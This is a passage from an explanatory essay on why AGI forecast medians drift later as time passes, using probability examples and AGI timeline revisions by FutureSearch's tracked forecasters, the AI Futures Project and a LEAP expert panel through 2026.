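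The same rule does not apply to medians. Suppose a forecaster always gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the coming year if it hasn't arrived already. At the end of 2026, the forecaster's median is 13.5 years away, in the middle of 2040. If 2027 passes without AGI, the median is still 13.5 years away, now in the middle of 2041. The median moves one year later every year until AGI arrives, and the forecaster can predict this without being incoherent.

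The forecaster's probability for a fixed date is consistent, because the average of its possible values a year later, weighted by their chances, equals its value now. At the end of 2026, the forecaster gives a 51.2% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. A year later, that probability will be 100% if AGI has arrived, which has a 5% chance, and 48.7% if it hasn't. The weighted average of the two is 51.2%. As long as AGI hasn't arrived, people see only the decline.

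The medians of other forecasts move later at different rates. Edith spread her probability evenly over the eight years from 2027, so her median moves half a year later for each year that passes without AGI. Ruth put so much probability in the four years to the end of 2030, and so little after 2035, that her median moves seven and a half years later if those four years pass without AGI.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

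FutureSearch tracks forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The forecasts come from 13 people, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself, each with at least two published forecasts. The tracker follows the same people over time, unlike a survey with new respondents each time. From 2023 to early 2025, most of them moved their dates earlier. During 2025, most of those who changed their dates moved them later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved their date earlier. The definitions don't fully match, and FutureSearch rounded the forecasts to four points in time, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single change.

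Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The passage of time can explain only a small part of this. If the chance of AGI were the same every year, nine months without AGI would have moved each median later by nine months. The rest came from new evidence and a new model.

As time passes without the event, a forecaster's median should move later unless new evidence suggests the event will come sooner. A median that stays at 2030 for a year therefore already reflects some such evidence. The AI Futures Project's medians for the Automated Coder moved substantially earlier in 2026.

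| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed the change mainly to METR's data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. In November the project moved its forecast earlier again, this time for the more demanding Superhuman AI Researcher.

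Three revisions in the same direction might mean that the forecasters were reacting too slowly, adjusting only partway to each piece of news. But if each revision had been equally likely to go either way, all three would still have gone in the same direction one time in four. The 13 people in FutureSearch's chart also don't provide 13 separate tests, because forecasters often defer to one another.

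A better reason to suspect that forecasters update too slowly is that some of the evidence was available earlier. thezvi argues that many of November's revisions should have been made months before, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast their research was moving. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues noted that researchers they respected at AI companies had earlier dates for automated research than their own, but gave this little weight. That was defensible at the time, since company staff may be biased and many other researchers had later dates. If such reports keep proving roughly right, outsiders who still discount them as heavily will make more revisions in a predictable direction.

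A repeated question about a fixed date gives a cleaner test than a series of medians, because the passage of time doesn't shift the answers in the same way. In the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP asked panelists how much AI will matter in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About as many people lowered their answer by more than one level (11%) as raised it by that much (15%). One rise in the averages may simply reflect nine months of surprising progress, but several more of the same size would suggest that the panel could have predicted them.
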